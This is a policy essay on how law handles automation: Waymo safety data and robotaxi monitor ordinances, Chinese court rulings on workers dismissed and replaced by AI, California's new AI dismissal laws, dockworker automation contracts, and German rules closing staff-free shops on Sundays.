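The main peer-reviewed study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and uses police crash reports and state mileage figures to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed in similar conditions. Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of improving living standards, summarised the differences in crashes that caused a reported injury:

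| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 96% lower |
| Involving only one vehicle | 93% lower |
| With pedestrians | 92% lower |
| With cyclists | 82% lower |
| With motorcyclists | 82% lower |
| Side impact | 74% lower |

Waymo has an interest in these results, but independent researchers have since reached similar ones. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It counted 64 crashes serious enough that a driver would normally report them to the police, or about 1.3 per million miles. That is 68 per cent below the rate for human drivers in the same places and years. At the human rate, the same mileage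 would have produced about 200 crashes.

The advantage varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). In Austin it was higher, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). A council in a new city therefore can't assume that it would get Phoenix's results.

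Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but insurance data suggest that this explains little of the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo than for drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than for people driving recent cars with modern driver-assistance features.

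Injury comparisons make driverless software look somewhat better than it is, because many driverless cars have nobody in them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the crashes of several companies' driverless vehicles with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers, and found that about half of the driverless vehicles were empty when they crashed. Among the more serious crashes, 28 per cent of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66 per cent of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless vehicles with people inside, the figure rose to 44 per cent. But a car travelling empty to its next passenger does put fewer people at risk, and a law requiring a monitor would add a person to that car, as the Arkansas judges noticed about firemen on trains.

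Jang also found that in serious rear-end crashes, human drivers hit the vehicle in front about as often as they were hit from behind. Driverless vehicles hit the vehicle in front only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind.

All this is strong evidence that Waymo's software drives more safely than people do in most of the places where researchers have tested it, and it would defeat a safety argument for keeping human drivers at the wheel. But Boston and Minneapolis proposed to let the software drive and add a person to watch it. Judging that proposal on safety grounds would require comparing Waymo's cars with and without a monitor. IIHS counted 25 police-reportable crashes in Waymo cars under human supervision, but there is no way to calculate a crash rate without knowing how far those cars drove.

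A monitor might brake in time to prevent a crash, but a bored one might miss the danger or grab the wheel when the car was already responding correctly. The crash figures don't show which happens more often.

### Could the law rest on jobs alone?

The question might never arise in an American court. Under the 1968 judgment and rational basis review, a council would not have to show that monitors prevent crashes. Its lawyers could say that a person in the car might stop it in an emergency or help a passenger who falls ill. Waymo's record would be a reason to vote against the ordinance, but probably not enough for a court to strike it down. However, the Fifth and Sixth Circuits did rely on evidence to reject Louisiana's and Tennessee's justifications for their casket laws. Waymo could try the same approach, but it would need data on monitors, and its strongest data are about drivers.

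If someone proved monitors useless, the city could still defend the law as protecting drivers' livelihoods. The law would then have a good chance of surviving a due process challenge, even in the Fifth and Sixth Circuits, which reject plain economic favouritism. The city could argue that the law benefits the public by preventing thousands of people from losing their incomes at once. A challenger would answer that drivers are as much a "discrete interest group" as funeral directors. That comparison seems unlikely to succeed, because the casket laws kept up the prices charged by a few licensed sellers, while legislatures have long passed laws to protect workers. *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish* (1937), one of the cases Black cited in 1968, upheld a minimum wage.

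The Commerce Clause would pose a greater legal risk. Black declined to weigh the railways' costs partly because that would have meant balancing money against lives, and he quoted an earlier decision suggesting that cost might matter in some cases. A city that admitted its law saved no lives would lose his best reason for ignoring the cost to interstate companies. Arkansas's exemption for short railways spared all 17 that operated only within the state, while most interstate railways remained subject to the law. Even that exemption survived because the judges could see safety reasons for it, such as the lower speeds on one short line.

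Still, an interstate business can comply with a requirement to carry a person more easily than with some other state rules. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law requiring curved mudguards on trucks because another state required straight ones, so a truck could not comply with both. A vehicle with a person in it can lawfully cross any state line. Justice Black thought the delay while trains picked up extra men at the Arkansas border was insignificant. A company running driverless trucks over long distances would have a stronger complaint than a railroad whose trains already carried most of their crew, or a robotaxi company whose cars never left the city.

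Outside the United States, whether such a law is lawful depends on how a court treats protecting jobs as an aim. An Indian government could cite the handloom judgment to defend a law that protects taxi drivers. Judges applying the European test would ask for evidence that monitors improve safety, and they would not accept the profitability of taxi firms as a justification instead. Protecting drivers might be a better argument, but the government would still have to explain why it was necessary to pay someone to sit in a robotaxi.

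That is also the hardest question for the policy. Former Uber drivers might get the monitoring jobs, but the policy wouldn't guarantee it, and at the minimum wage the jobs might pay less than driving did. If the wage made robotaxis too expensive to run, more people would travel with human drivers and, judging by the IIHS figures, more of them would crash. The Arkansas crew requirement cost the railways money but might have improved safety, whereas requiring monitors in robotaxis could lead to more injuries.

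The measure that Arkansas voters accepted in 1972 protected the people who held the jobs but let the jobs disappear. A city could similarly pay ride-share drivers without requiring anyone to sit in a driverless car. This would be harder because ride-share drivers work irregular hours and often for more than one app, so the city would first have to decide who counted as a driver and how much income to protect.

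## Dismissals in China and dock contracts in America: labour law against replacement

Labour law, like the Arkansas measure of 1972, can protect workers without preserving their jobs. In several recent disputes over AI, Chinese courts have made employers pay for replacing workers without restricting which machines the employers use. American dockworkers have gone further by bargaining for limits on the machines.

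### Zhou's dismissal in Hangzhou

In November 2022 a man surnamed Zhou joined a technology company in Hangzhou as a quality assurance supervisor. He checked the answers that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, gave users, and filtered out anything that was illegal or violated someone's privacy. He earned 25,000 yuan a month, or about $3,640. Later the models took over this checking, and the company offered him a lower-ranking job at 15,000 yuan. He refused. The company then ended his contract, citing restructuring and a reduced need for staff, and offered him 311,695 yuan (about $45,000) in compensation, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*.

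Zhou wanted more, so he took the dispute to arbitration, as Chinese workers must before they can go to court. The arbitrators found that the company had dismissed him unlawfully and owed him additional compensation. The company sued in August 2025 and lost in the Yuhang District Court, then lost its appeal to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court. On 28 April 2026, the Hangzhou court published the case in a set of examples for AI companies and their workers, as Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) recounts.

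The company had to pay Zhou more than 260,000 yuan, or roughly $38,000 (Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*). It is unclear whether this was on top of the 311,695 yuan, but the arbitrators' support for "additional" compensation suggests it was. Otherwise, Zhou would have won less than he had turned down.

The case turned on Article 40(3) of China's Labour Contract Law, which lets an employer dismiss a worker who has done nothing wrong. The employer must give thirty days' notice or an extra month's pay, and must show that:

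1. a major change has occurred in the "objective circumstances" on which the parties based the contract;
2. the change has made the contract impossible to perform;
3. the employer consulted the worker about new terms and they could not agree.

An employer that meets these conditions pays ordinary severance, but one that dismisses a worker unlawfully owes twice as much under Article 87. So these disputes are often about whether the employer owes the additional amount.

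Zhou's employer failed on all three points. The court said that a major change typically means something like a merger or a relocation, and that adopting AI was a business choice. The company was not downsizing or in financial difficulty, and had not shown that it was "impossible to continue the employment contract" (the court's words, translated by Pak, 2026, in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*). The court also did not think that a job with a 40 per cent pay cut was a reasonable offer.

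### Why adopting AI was not an "objective" change

Beijing arbitrators had already explained the reasoning more fully in the case of Liu, a map-data collector who had worked for the same company since July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched from manual to AI-driven data collection and abolished his whole department. It dismissed him at the end of that year under Article 40(3). He won at arbitration, and two courts upheld the result, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

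Under Beijing's guidelines, an objective change is one that neither side could have foreseen when they made the contract. It must prevent them from carrying out the contract's main terms, or make those terms so expensive to carry out that requiring it would be plainly unfair. The examples are natural disasters and changes in law or policy that force a company to move, stop production or switch to other products. The arbitrators reasoned that such events lie outside a company's ordinary decisions, whereas Liu's employer had adopted AI to compete. By dismissing him, it had passed a normal business risk on to him (环球网's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确:构成违法解除* (2025)).

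This argument assumes that the company could have foreseen the change and that it controlled the change. The first claim is weak in Liu's case, because few employers in 2009 could have predicted that AI would collect map data fifteen years later. The second is more convincing, since nobody ordered the company to switch to AI, but a company whose rivals have all cut costs with AI may have little choice.

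Wei, a graphic designer, lost his job when his employer abolished the post and created a broader design role, arguing that AI could do the old work. The courts awarded him about 35,000 yuan more than the company had paid. But Judge Chen Shiyuan of the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court explained that AI replacement could sometimes count as an objective change, 赵, 陈 and 张 (2026) report in *岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！广州法院判了*. A court should ask whether replacement in that industry and job has become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control, whether the work has permanently disappeared, and whether training or a transfer could have kept the worker employed.

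As AI improves, employers will find it easier to meet one part of this test, proving that a machine can do the whole job. Another part will become harder to meet, because a company that signs a contract in 2026 can hardly claim later that it didn't know AI might replace the employee.

Many employers have failed on simpler grounds. In a Yantai case that the local news site Shuimu (2026) reported in November, a company said that a smarter finance system had made its cashier, Kang, unnecessary. The court found no proof that the new system had caused the company to abolish the job, and noted that other people still worked in the finance department. The company had decided that Kang was unsuitable for its vacancies before the two sides met, then said at the meeting that it would not pursue a transfer. Its own trade union objected in writing. Kang received another 78,000 yuan.

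### What the rulings do to employers

Under these rulings, a company that replaces someone with AI must first look for a reasonable alternative job or negotiate a departure, or risk paying double the ordinary severance. None of the courts told the employer to switch off its AI or keep a person in the old role. Chinese law lets workers who win such cases ask for their jobs back, but Zhou and Liu asked for money.

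Chinese law recognises technology as a reason for layoffs. Under Article 41, a company that introduces a major technological innovation may cut twenty or more jobs, or at least a tenth of its workforce, if it still needs to do so after changing its employees' contracts. It must explain the plan to the union or the whole staff thirty days ahead, listen to their views and report the plan to the labour authorities. A company that replaces thirty people with AI can therefore rely on Article 41, while one that replaces a single person must argue that AI changed the "objective circumstances", as an earthquake would. Judge Chen pointed to this division when she said that "objective circumstances" exclude the situations covered by the rules on economic layoffs.

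The Hangzhou ruling is a *typical case*, which carries less weight in China than a precedent does in the United States, although Caixin called it a "significant precedent". Earlier judgments do not generally bind Chinese courts. The Supreme People's Court issues "guiding cases", which other courts should refer to in similar disputes, but typical cases rank below these. Courts and government agencies publish typical cases to show how they interpret the law and to discourage bad behaviour. A judge in another province can disagree with them, so the agreement among decisions from Beijing, Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Yantai is better evidence of where Chinese law stands than the Hangzhou ruling alone.

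China's national government wants companies to adopt AI quickly, and aims for more than 90 per cent of the country to use AI devices and agents by 2030. Lu Jingbo, a lawyer who advises the national trade union federation, told the state broadcaster CGTN that this policy does not entitle companies to keep all the gains while workers bear the costs. Ma Yide, a member of the national legislature, has proposed a stronger rule that would require companies to report the likely effect on jobs to regulators before replacing workers on a large scale (Wang (2026), in *Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal*).

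An employer can avoid the double payment by never hiring the worker. *AI时代，不敢裁员也不愿招聘* ("In the AI age, afraid to lay off and unwilling to hire"), a commentary by 斯凯有话说 (2026), describes Chinese companies leaving vacancies open, taking on fewer graduates and cutting outsourced staff. When someone resigns, a manager might ask the team to cope with AI for three months and then see whether it needs a replacement. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, and a weak economy would also reduce hiring. But the rulings do create an incentive not to hire, because they make it more expensive to dismiss a worker but not to leave a job unfilled.

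### Mass layoffs in the European Union

A European government might go beyond compensation and require employers to get permission before laying people off. The EU Court of Justice considered such a rule in *AGET Iraklis* in December 2016. A Greek cement company controlled by the French group Lafarge wanted to close its plant in Chalkida, which employed 236 people, but the labour minister blocked the layoffs. Greek law allowed the minister to block a mass layoff if the employer and its workers could not agree on it, after considering the state of the labour market, the company's situation and the interests of the national economy.

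The Court accepted that a state may require its approval for mass layoffs, in addition to the worker consultation and notice to the authorities that EU legislation requires, provided that this does not make layoffs impossible in practice. The Greek rule restricted Lafarge's freedom to run a business in another member state, but protecting workers and keeping people employed are legitimate reasons for doing so. A state may therefore protect the jobs of people who work in a trade, but not the trade's profits, as Barcelona tried to do for taxis.

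The Greek rule failed anyway. "The interests of the national economy" was a purely economic aim, so the minister could not rely on it. The other two criteria were relevant to protecting workers, but they were so vague that an employer could not tell when the minister would refuse, and a court could not easily check whether the minister had used the power properly. Greece's severe unemployment did not change the outcome.

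A government that wanted to control AI layoffs could therefore refuse permission only where an employer had not offered retraining, or had a suitable vacancy and did not offer it to the worker. Those criteria resemble those Judge Chen described in Guangzhou, and an employer could know in advance how to meet them. A power to refuse whenever AI threatened "social stability" would probably fail as the Greek law did.

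The EU's AI Act would not prevent such a rule. Article 2(11) allows member states to keep or introduce laws that better protect workers' rights when employers use AI, and to encourage collective agreements that do so. Without it, the Act's common requirements for AI systems might have prevented states from adding their own. The provision gives workers no right to keep a job, and it leaves the rules on free movement in place, so a national law would still have to pass the test in *AGET Iraklis*. It is also debatable whether the provision covers a ban on replacement, because the phrase "rights in respect of the use of AI systems by employers" fits a rule about surveillance or automated scoring more naturally than a rule about who should do the work.

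National dismissal laws in Europe often accept new technology as a reason for dismissal more readily than Article 40(3) does. French law lists technological change among the economic grounds for dismissal, and Spanish law accepts technical reasons such as new equipment. An employer there must still prove its case and follow the procedure, but it does not have to show that the change was outside its control.

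### California's rules on dismissals

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws that are less like the Chinese rulings than they sound. One, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers how an employer decides to dismiss someone but does not restrict replacing that person with AI.

From 1 July 2027, Californian employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely mainly on one, a person must corroborate its result, and the employer may not use a result that the person cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied mainly on a system and that a person reviewed the decision. The worker can then ask for a description of the personal data involved. Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

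The signed law requires a looser review than the Californian bill that Khan described, under which a manager had to compile separate evidence. The reviewer may use personnel files or interviews, but may also use the same data that produced the system's output. If a system gives a warehouse worker a low score because a scanner recorded too few parcels, a manager could check the scanner's records, find the same number and approve the dismissal. That check would catch a mistake in the calculation but might miss a broken scanner.

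Newsom had vetoed an earlier version of the bill in October 2025. That version would also have required employers to tell job applicants and employees about automated systems, and he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", according to the National Law Review. The new version requires notice only after an employer has relied primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss someone.

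Neither version would have saved Zhou's job. Most Californian employers can dismiss workers without giving a reason, so a manager who compared Zhou's salary with the price of an AI model could have let him go. Kobie (2026), in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, notes that Californians can still lose their jobs to AI, but a human has to make the decision.

The companion law, SB 951, does deal with replacement, though only by requiring employers to report it. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) tracks how the legislature weakened the bill before passing it:

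| | Early version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to workers | 90 days before AI displaces 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce | The existing 60 days for mass layoffs, relocations and closures, with added details about AI |
| Other jobs with the employer | Larger employers must let displaced workers bid first | No such right |
| Dismissal during the notice period | Only for a substantiated cause | No such limit |
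| Employers that stop hiring because of AI | Must notify the state | A state report on the subject by 2028 |

An employer must now state how many layoffs are substantially due to AI or other automation, which tasks the technology will take over, and what type of system it is. The state will publish quarterly summaries. The rule applies to workplaces that have employed at least 75 people in the past year, and a mass layoff means laying off at least 50 people within thirty days (GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026)), so a company that replaces its staff a few at a time can avoid the rule.

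The law's main benefit may be information. A California State Assembly committee analysis said that policymakers lacked reliable data on when AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes. New York's experience suggests that this data will be hard to get. The state began asking employers in early 2025 whether AI was a reason for their layoffs, and none had said yes when TechTarget published *Bans on AI layoffs*. *Bans on AI layoffs* suggests that employers may be citing other reasons. California's more detailed questions might make that harder, but the employer still decides which cause to report.

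Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that unions supported both laws and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed them because of the cost. SB 947 also lets a union and an employer opt out of its rules if their contract explicitly says so and protects workers from algorithmic management. A union with enough bargaining power might get better terms than the statute offers.

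### Container rules on the docks

Dockworkers on the US Atlantic and Gulf coasts have long had that power. For most of the industry's history, they moved cargo on and off ships piece by piece. The shipping container, which spread in the 1960s, made much of the work at the pier unnecessary because a company could pack goods inland and have a crane lift the whole box aboard unopened.

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union on those coasts, negotiated payments on containers, known as container royalties, and rules on who could pack and unpack them, instead of trying to ban containers. Dockworkers had to pack or unpack certain containers at the pier if anyone other than the cargo owner's employees would otherwise have done the work within fifty miles of the port. A shipping line that broke the rules owed $1,000 per container.

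Trucking and warehouse companies near the ports complained that the union was taking their work. US law generally forbids a union to use its own employer to pressure other businesses. But under the doctrine of *work preservation*, a union may bargain to keep work that its members have traditionally done, if their employer has the power to assign it. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces this law, decided that packing containers inland had never been dockworkers' work.

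The US Supreme Court disagreed with the agency's approach by five votes to four in *NLRB v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1980). The agency had looked at where the work now took place and who did it. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that it should have started with what dockworkers did before containers and asked how their new tasks related to the old ones. Otherwise a union would lose its right to bargain over a technology because that technology had moved the work elsewhere.

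The case returned to the Court in 1985, after the agency accepted most of the rules but rejected their use against some truckers and warehouses. The agency reasoned that containers had eliminated the dockworkers' part of that work, so the union was trying to acquire new work. The Court upheld the rules by six votes to three. Justice William Brennan wrote that an agreement to preserve work should not be condemned just because an innovation had made the work unnecessary, since unions seek such agreements for exactly that reason. The harm to truckers and warehouse workers did not matter either, as long as the union's purpose was to protect its own members.

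Because the shipping lines had agreed to the rules, the dockworkers did not have to argue that the extra handling improved safety, as Arkansas had to for its train crew rules.

US law limits such agreements only slightly. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 bans featherbedding, but only where a union makes an employer pay for services that nobody performs or will perform. In 1953 the Supreme Court allowed a printers' union to insist on payment for "bogus" type, which its members set by hand to duplicate advertisements that newspapers had received ready to print. The printers actually did this work, even though the newspapers usually melted the type down afterwards. Congress had considered a broader ban on unnecessary jobs, but dropped it partly because courts would have had to decide how many workers each job needed. A union could therefore lawfully ask for a person to watch an AI system, as long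 as the person actually watched it.

The container rules were upheld under labour law but failed under shipping law. The Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping, found that they unfairly discriminated between customers, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision in 1988. The shipping lines and the union could agree on how to divide the work, but they could not make some cargo owners pay for that agreement in ways that broke shipping law.

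### The 2024–2030 dock contract

The union's disputes have since shifted from containers to the cranes and vehicles that handle them. Its members went on strike for three days in October 2024, closing ports from Maine to Texas, and went back to work after employers offered a 62 per cent pay rise over six years. The two sides didn't agree on automation until January 2025, and almost 99 per cent of the members who voted approved the deal the following month.

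The contract continues a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment, but the contract also covers staffing and worker protections. The two sides said the deal would protect existing jobs and allow technology that created more. A port can make its cranes more productive, but it can't remove people from the operation altogether before the contract ends on 30 September 2030.

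These clauses come closer than the Chinese rulings to reserving a role for humans. They keep a person at work, apply to future hires as well as current ones, and restrict the technology itself. But they cover a single industry on two coasts and last only as long as employers keep agreeing to them. The union got them because ships could not unload without its members. If ports elsewhere automated and took enough of the trade, or if Congress limited dock strikes, the next contract could be much weaker.

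Dockworkers on the Pacific coast made a different bargain in 1960, letting employers introduce labour-saving machinery in return for protection from layoffs and a fund for early retirement. The agreement gave existing workers a share of the savings but did much less for people who might have worked on the docks later.

### Does a right to work support these limits?

The Chinese rulings depend on the wording of a contract law, and the American dock rules depend on freedom to bargain. Some scholars would strengthen such protections by basing them on a human right to work. (This is unrelated to American "right-to-work" laws, which stop unions and employers from making union fees a condition of employment.) If workers had such a right, a state might be required, not just permitted, to restrict AI.

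Campa (2025) argues in *Human Right to Work and Humanlike AI at Work* that leaving jobs entirely to supply and demand conflicts with many national constitutions and with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes rights to work, to free choice of employment and to protection against unemployment. He also rejects the common reply that technology creates as many jobs as it destroys, because even if it does, the people who get the new jobs may not be the ones who lost the old ones. He cites Dukaan, an Indian e-commerce company that replaced 90 per cent of its customer support staff, 23 people, with a chatbot that one employee had built in two days. Unemployment statistics will not show what happened to those 23 people, and they leave out workers who have stopped looking for jobs.

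Campa is right that stable employment figures do not make these losses harmless, but it is harder to justify a limit on AI on that basis. The main treaty on the subject, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, lists training programmes and policies for full employment among the steps that states should take. The UN committee that monitors it has said that the right to work is not an absolute right to obtain employment, though it includes a right not to lose a job unfairly. China has ratified the treaty, but the United States has not.

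On this reading, the right supports the Chinese courts' rulings much more strongly than it does the ban on automated terminals. It gives a worker a claim to fair treatment and to help finding other work. A state could meet that claim through retraining, shorter working hours or public jobs, and Campa lists the first two among the remedies that Keynesian economists favour. The right would become a strong argument for keeping machines out of particular roles only if those measures failed. That could happen if AI became cheaper than people at nearly everything, since retraining helps only when there is other work to train for.

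A labour court in Las Palmas, in Spain's Canary Islands, went further in 2019. It ruled that a company had unfairly dismissed an administrative worker it replaced with software, and reasoned that automating a job merely to cut costs expands the freedom to run a business at the expense of the constitutional right to work. Few employers could meet that standard if courts applied it generally, because most companies automate at least partly to save money. The court's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with Spanish law, which accepts technical reasons for dismissal.

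People without a job have a right to work too. The container rules protected dockworkers by taking work from truckers and warehouse staff, some of whom were presumably paid less. A rule that makes dismissal expensive protects current employees but may discourage companies from hiring graduates. Courts hear from employees who lose their jobs but hardly ever from applicants a company decided not to hire, so they are likely to give too much weight to the employees' interests.

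Compensation does not satisfy the right either. Zhou won at every stage, but according to 斯凯有话说, he had still not found new work more than a year after losing his job.

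## Germany's staff-free supermarkets and the Sunday rest

Dismissal rules and dock contracts protect people's work, and German law also protects a day of rest from it. Most shops must close on Sundays, which gives their employees the same day off as most other people. When a supermarket chain opened branches that needed no employees, the courts had to decide whether those branches had to close on Sundays too.

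### Sunday in the constitution

The Weimar constitution of 1919 protected Sundays and public holidays as days of rest from work and of "spiritual elevation". Article 140 of the Basic Law, Germany's present constitution, keeps that provision in force. The provision leaves the details to ordinary legislation, and since 2006 each of the sixteen states has been free to write its own rules on shop hours.

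Berlin's generous law on opening hours let shops open around the clock from Monday to Saturday, and from 1 p.m. to 8 p.m. on the four Advent Sundays before Christmas. The city could also allow opening on four more Sundays or holidays a year if it judged this to be in the public interest. The region's Protestant church and the Catholic Archdiocese of Berlin challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled on 1 December 2009 in case 1 BvR 2857/07. The journal *Gewerbemiete und Teileigentum* (2009) reprinted the judgment.

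Unlike the opticians, loom owners and railways in earlier cases, who objected to restrictions on themselves, the churches complained that Berlin had restricted shops too little. The Court partly agreed. It held that freedom of religion obliges the state to protect religious life as well as leave it alone, and that the Sunday provision sets the minimum level of protection. Legislatures have wide discretion over how to provide that protection, and the Court steps in only if they do nothing, choose plainly unsuitable measures or fall far short of the goal.

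The judges split five to three over whether churches could use religious freedom to enforce the Sunday provision but agreed unanimously on what it requires, according to the research service of Germany's federal parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, 2009). Germany's constitution therefore requires some Sunday closing, whereas nothing obliges Rhode Island to keep its cashier ratio.

A state's law must clearly make rest the rule on Sundays, and any exception for shops needs a reason that respects Sunday rest. Retailers' interest in sales and customers' everyday wish to shop are "generally not enough to justify exceptions", in Religion News Service's translation (2009). The more shops, goods and places an exception covers, the stronger the reason must be.

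Berlin had justified opening shops on Advent Sundays by its role as a metropolis, which the judges saw as no different from the commercial interest in opening. They struck down the Advent rule because it removed a whole month of Sundays from protection, but kept it in force for the rest of that season because shops had already made their plans. They upheld the power to open shops on four other days, but interpreted it narrowly.

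### Why everyone should rest on the same day

Labour law already limited shop workers' hours, so the Court had to explain why that was not enough. It said that labour law protects people individually. A couple with different days off cannot spend them together, and a club cannot easily meet if half its members are at work. The judges valued Sunday because it is "synchronous", meaning that families, clubs, unions and political parties can plan around a day that most people have free.

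The Court also connected this to democracy, noting that German federal elections must take place on a Sunday or public holiday. Two experts on working time, Peter Knauth and Friedhelm Nachreiner, testified that people suffer more psychological and social harm when employers extend night and shift work and also take away the common day of rest. The Court saw a link to human dignity too, because a protected Sunday limits thinking in terms of economic utility.

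Many Germans work on Sundays. The Court accepted work "despite Sunday", such as policing, medicine and electricity supply, and work "for Sunday", such as running restaurants and trains that help other people enjoy the day. It also accepted some factory work, partly because the public hardly notices it. It treated shops differently because they make a Sunday street look and sound like a weekday one. Both customers and employees create this bustle, and it affects people who want neither to work nor to shop.

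The president of Germany's Humanist Association (HVD) regretted in the HVD's *Advent protected by constitutional judge* that the Court had derived Sunday rest from religion. But the judges reasoned that the constitution itself singles out Sunday, and that people of any belief or none can use the day for rest and reflection.

The cost to the economy was harder to judge. Matthias Queck, a retail analyst, told DW that nobody could know how much turnover shops were losing until people got used to Sunday opening. The Court thought Sunday shopping mostly moved purchases from one day to another, but it relied partly on a study published by the service workers' union Verdi, which opposes Sunday trading.

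### Supermarkets with nobody in them

Tegut, a supermarket chain based in Fulda in the state of Hesse, runs small automated shops called "teo". Customers let themselves in and pay digitally. The company argued that the Sunday rule had no purpose in such a shop because nobody worked there.

The Hessian Administrative Court, Hesse's highest court for disputes with public authorities, rejected this argument on 22 December 2023 in case 8 B 77/22. It held that the rule applied whether or not staff were present during a sale. From January 2024 Tegut had to close 25 teo shops on Sundays and holidays, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Teo-Minimarkets in Hessen open again on Sundays*. Branches near railway stations could stay open under existing exceptions, according to Zukunft des Einkaufens' *Tegut Teo bleibt aufgrund von Gerichtsurteil in Hessen an Sonn- und Feiertagen*.

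The administrative court in Augsburg, Bavaria (VG Augsburg), adopted the Hessian court's reasoning seven months later, in *Erfolgloser Eilantrag gegen Schließung eines Verkaufsraums nach mehrfachen Verstößen gegen die Ladenschlusszeiten* (2024). The shop was a room of about ten square metres where eight vending machines sold imported sweets, energy drinks and alcohol. It stayed open around the clock from Friday to Sunday. The city ordered it to keep normal shop hours, and the owner asked the court to suspend the order while her lawsuit continued.

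She argued that the law on shop hours had always assumed direct contact with customers. She also relied on guidance from a Bavarian ministry, which said in 2021 that "digital mini-supermarkets" were not shops under the law. The court replied that a ministry could not change a statute through guidance. It held that the statute covered any shop that was open to the public and sold goods to anyone who came in, with or without staff.

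The court also adopted the city's reasons why a shop might disturb Sunday without employing anyone. A single vending machine on the street falls outside the law, but a room full of them looks like a shop and its wider range attracts more customers at the same time, so the public notices people doing their weekday shopping on a Sunday. The city added that the owner gained an advantage over shops that had to close. This is a weaker reason for protecting Sunday, because it concerns competition between retailers.

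### What the ban protects when nobody is working

When a supermarket has no workers to protect, the case for closing it on Sundays rests on public quiet and a shared day of rest. These aims were enough to keep staff-free shops closed in Hesse and Augsburg. They resemble "living together", which European judges have accepted as a reason for banning face veils.

In these cases, the courts considered only whether existing statutes covered staff-free shops, not whether the constitution would let a state exempt them. The Augsburg court examined the law only briefly, as is usual in urgent proceedings. The order it upheld also closed the shop after 8 p.m. on weekdays, which the constitutional protection of Sunday does not support.

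The ban closed staffed and automated shops alike, so Tegut could not have opened on Sunday by hiring a cashier. It protected time that people could spend together, but it did not reserve any role for humans.

How much a small automated shop disturbs that time is debatable. Stefan Naas, a politician in the liberal FDP, argued that such shops would not spoil a peaceful Sunday (Ensor, 2024). A few people buying milk probably make less noise than the customers of a restaurant, which is allowed to open. The Constitutional Court would answer that a restaurant helps people enjoy their Sunday, while shopping is an ordinary weekday chore. That distinction makes sense for shopping at a department store, but less for buying milk when you have run out.

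Online shopping is also hard to fit into the argument. Retailers told the Court in 2009 that the closing rules favoured online sellers, and the judges replied only that online trade operates under fundamentally different conditions. Ordering groceries online doesn't disturb the neighbours, but it may give warehouse or delivery workers more to do, whereas a purchase in a teo gives nobody any work that day. The law seems to protect the public appearance of Sunday more consistently than it protects people from having to work.

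### Hesse exempts automated shops

Sunday sales kept some of these shops in business. In March 2024 the FDP and the centre-right CDU in Wiesbaden, the state capital, warned that several of the shops might have to close for good (Stadtverordnetenversammlung Wiesbaden, *Vollautomatisierte Kleinstmärkte in Wiesbaden ansiedeln*, 2024).

Two months later the CDU, the FDP and the centre-left SPD introduced a bill in the state parliament, the Hessischer Landtag's *Drittes Gesetz zur Änderung des Hessischen Ladenöffnungsgesetzes*. It allowed "digital mini-supermarkets" to open for all 24 hours of a Sunday, on three conditions:

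1. The sales area is no larger than 120 square metres.
2. The shop sells only food, drink, tobacco and similar goods, household products and toiletries.
3. The shop is fully automated, and nobody works there on a Sunday, even to refill the shelves.

The sponsors argued that the exemption left the core of Sunday protection untouched because no employee lost a day of rest, and that small shops with a limited range would attract only a moderate number of customers. They also claimed that the shops helped social life, since older people could go out for a few things on a Sunday and meet their neighbours.

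These last two claims are in some tension, because the shop needs few visitors to keep the street quiet but enough to make it a meeting place. The sponsors offered no evidence that people meet there, and customers in a shop without staff have no cashier to talk to.

The bill also gave automated shops a legal advantage over staffed ones. Kiosks, bakeries, florists and farm shops may open on Sundays for at most six hours, because somebody has to work in them, while a digital mini-supermarket may open all day. The mini-supermarket must also run without sales staff throughout the week, so a village grocer can't serve customers in person until Saturday and switch to machines on Sunday. A rule meant to protect workers' rest therefore gives shopkeepers a reason to employ no sales staff at all.

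### Churches, unions, villages and retailers

Two parliamentary committees heard objections to the bill in June 2024. The written statements, collected in the Hessischer Landtag's *Stellungnahmen der Anzuhörenden zur mündlichen Anhörung des Arbeits- und Sozialpolitischen Ausschusses* (2024), show that the dispute was not simply between believers and businesses.

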